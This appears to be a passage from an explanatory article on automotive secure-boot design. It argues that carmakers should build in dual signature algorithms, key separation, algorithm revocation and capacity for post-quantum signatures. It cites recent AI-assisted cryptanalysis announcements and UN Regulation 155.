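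Two announcements in late 2026 show how quickly the assumption can come into question. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, November 2026) concerns an old form of a widely used signature method. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other makes the keys easier to break in bulk. A carmaker that still relies on 1024-bit RSA, perhaps in an old gateway or a supplier's tool, has a specific reason to replace it.

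The second announcement is broader but less specific. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms, so the statement gives no grounds for saying that any particular car or the MACs used in vehicles are affected.

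A carmaker can still learn from the timing. Both companies responded by moving their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, which they can do because they can change the software on their servers. With secure boot, nobody can rewrite the first piece of a car's start-up code, so if that code supports only one signature algorithm, the carmaker has to replace the chip to change the algorithm.

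An update sent after the algorithm has failed may come too late. The car would check the maker's instruction to switch with the broken algorithm, so it couldn't distinguish the instruction from an attacker's forgery. The means of switching has to be in the car beforehand:

- The permanent start-up code should support two signature algorithms that rest on different mathematical problems, and require a valid signature from each. An attacker then has to break both.
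- The maker should keep the two private keys in separate places, under the control of different people.
- The car needs a way to stop accepting an algorithm for good. Otherwise an attacker can keep presenting files that use the broken one.
- The HSM needs spare memory and processing time, because some newer signatures are much larger. One of the US post-quantum standards, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common older type.

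A 2,420-byte signature is small enough for updates, since it adds little more than 1% to a 200 KiB file. Checking two signatures at start-up may take too long for a controller that has to be ready within 100 ms, so the maker would have to measure the time. Because both signatures are required, losing either private key stops all updates, so each key needs a secure backup.

Regulation 155 already lists as threats the use of cryptographic algorithms that are outdated or soon will be, and the use of short keys for long periods. A maker seeking approval should therefore be able to explain how a car will change algorithms during its life.

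Updates also need someone to sign them. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN's working party on automated vehicles how cars will stay safe if their maker ceases operations and can't meet its duties after sale. A maker could deposit its signing keys and source code with a trusted third party, although attackers could then target that party too. Without such an arrangement, the assurance case needs an end date, after which the gate no longer lets the automated driving function switch on but a person can still drive the car.
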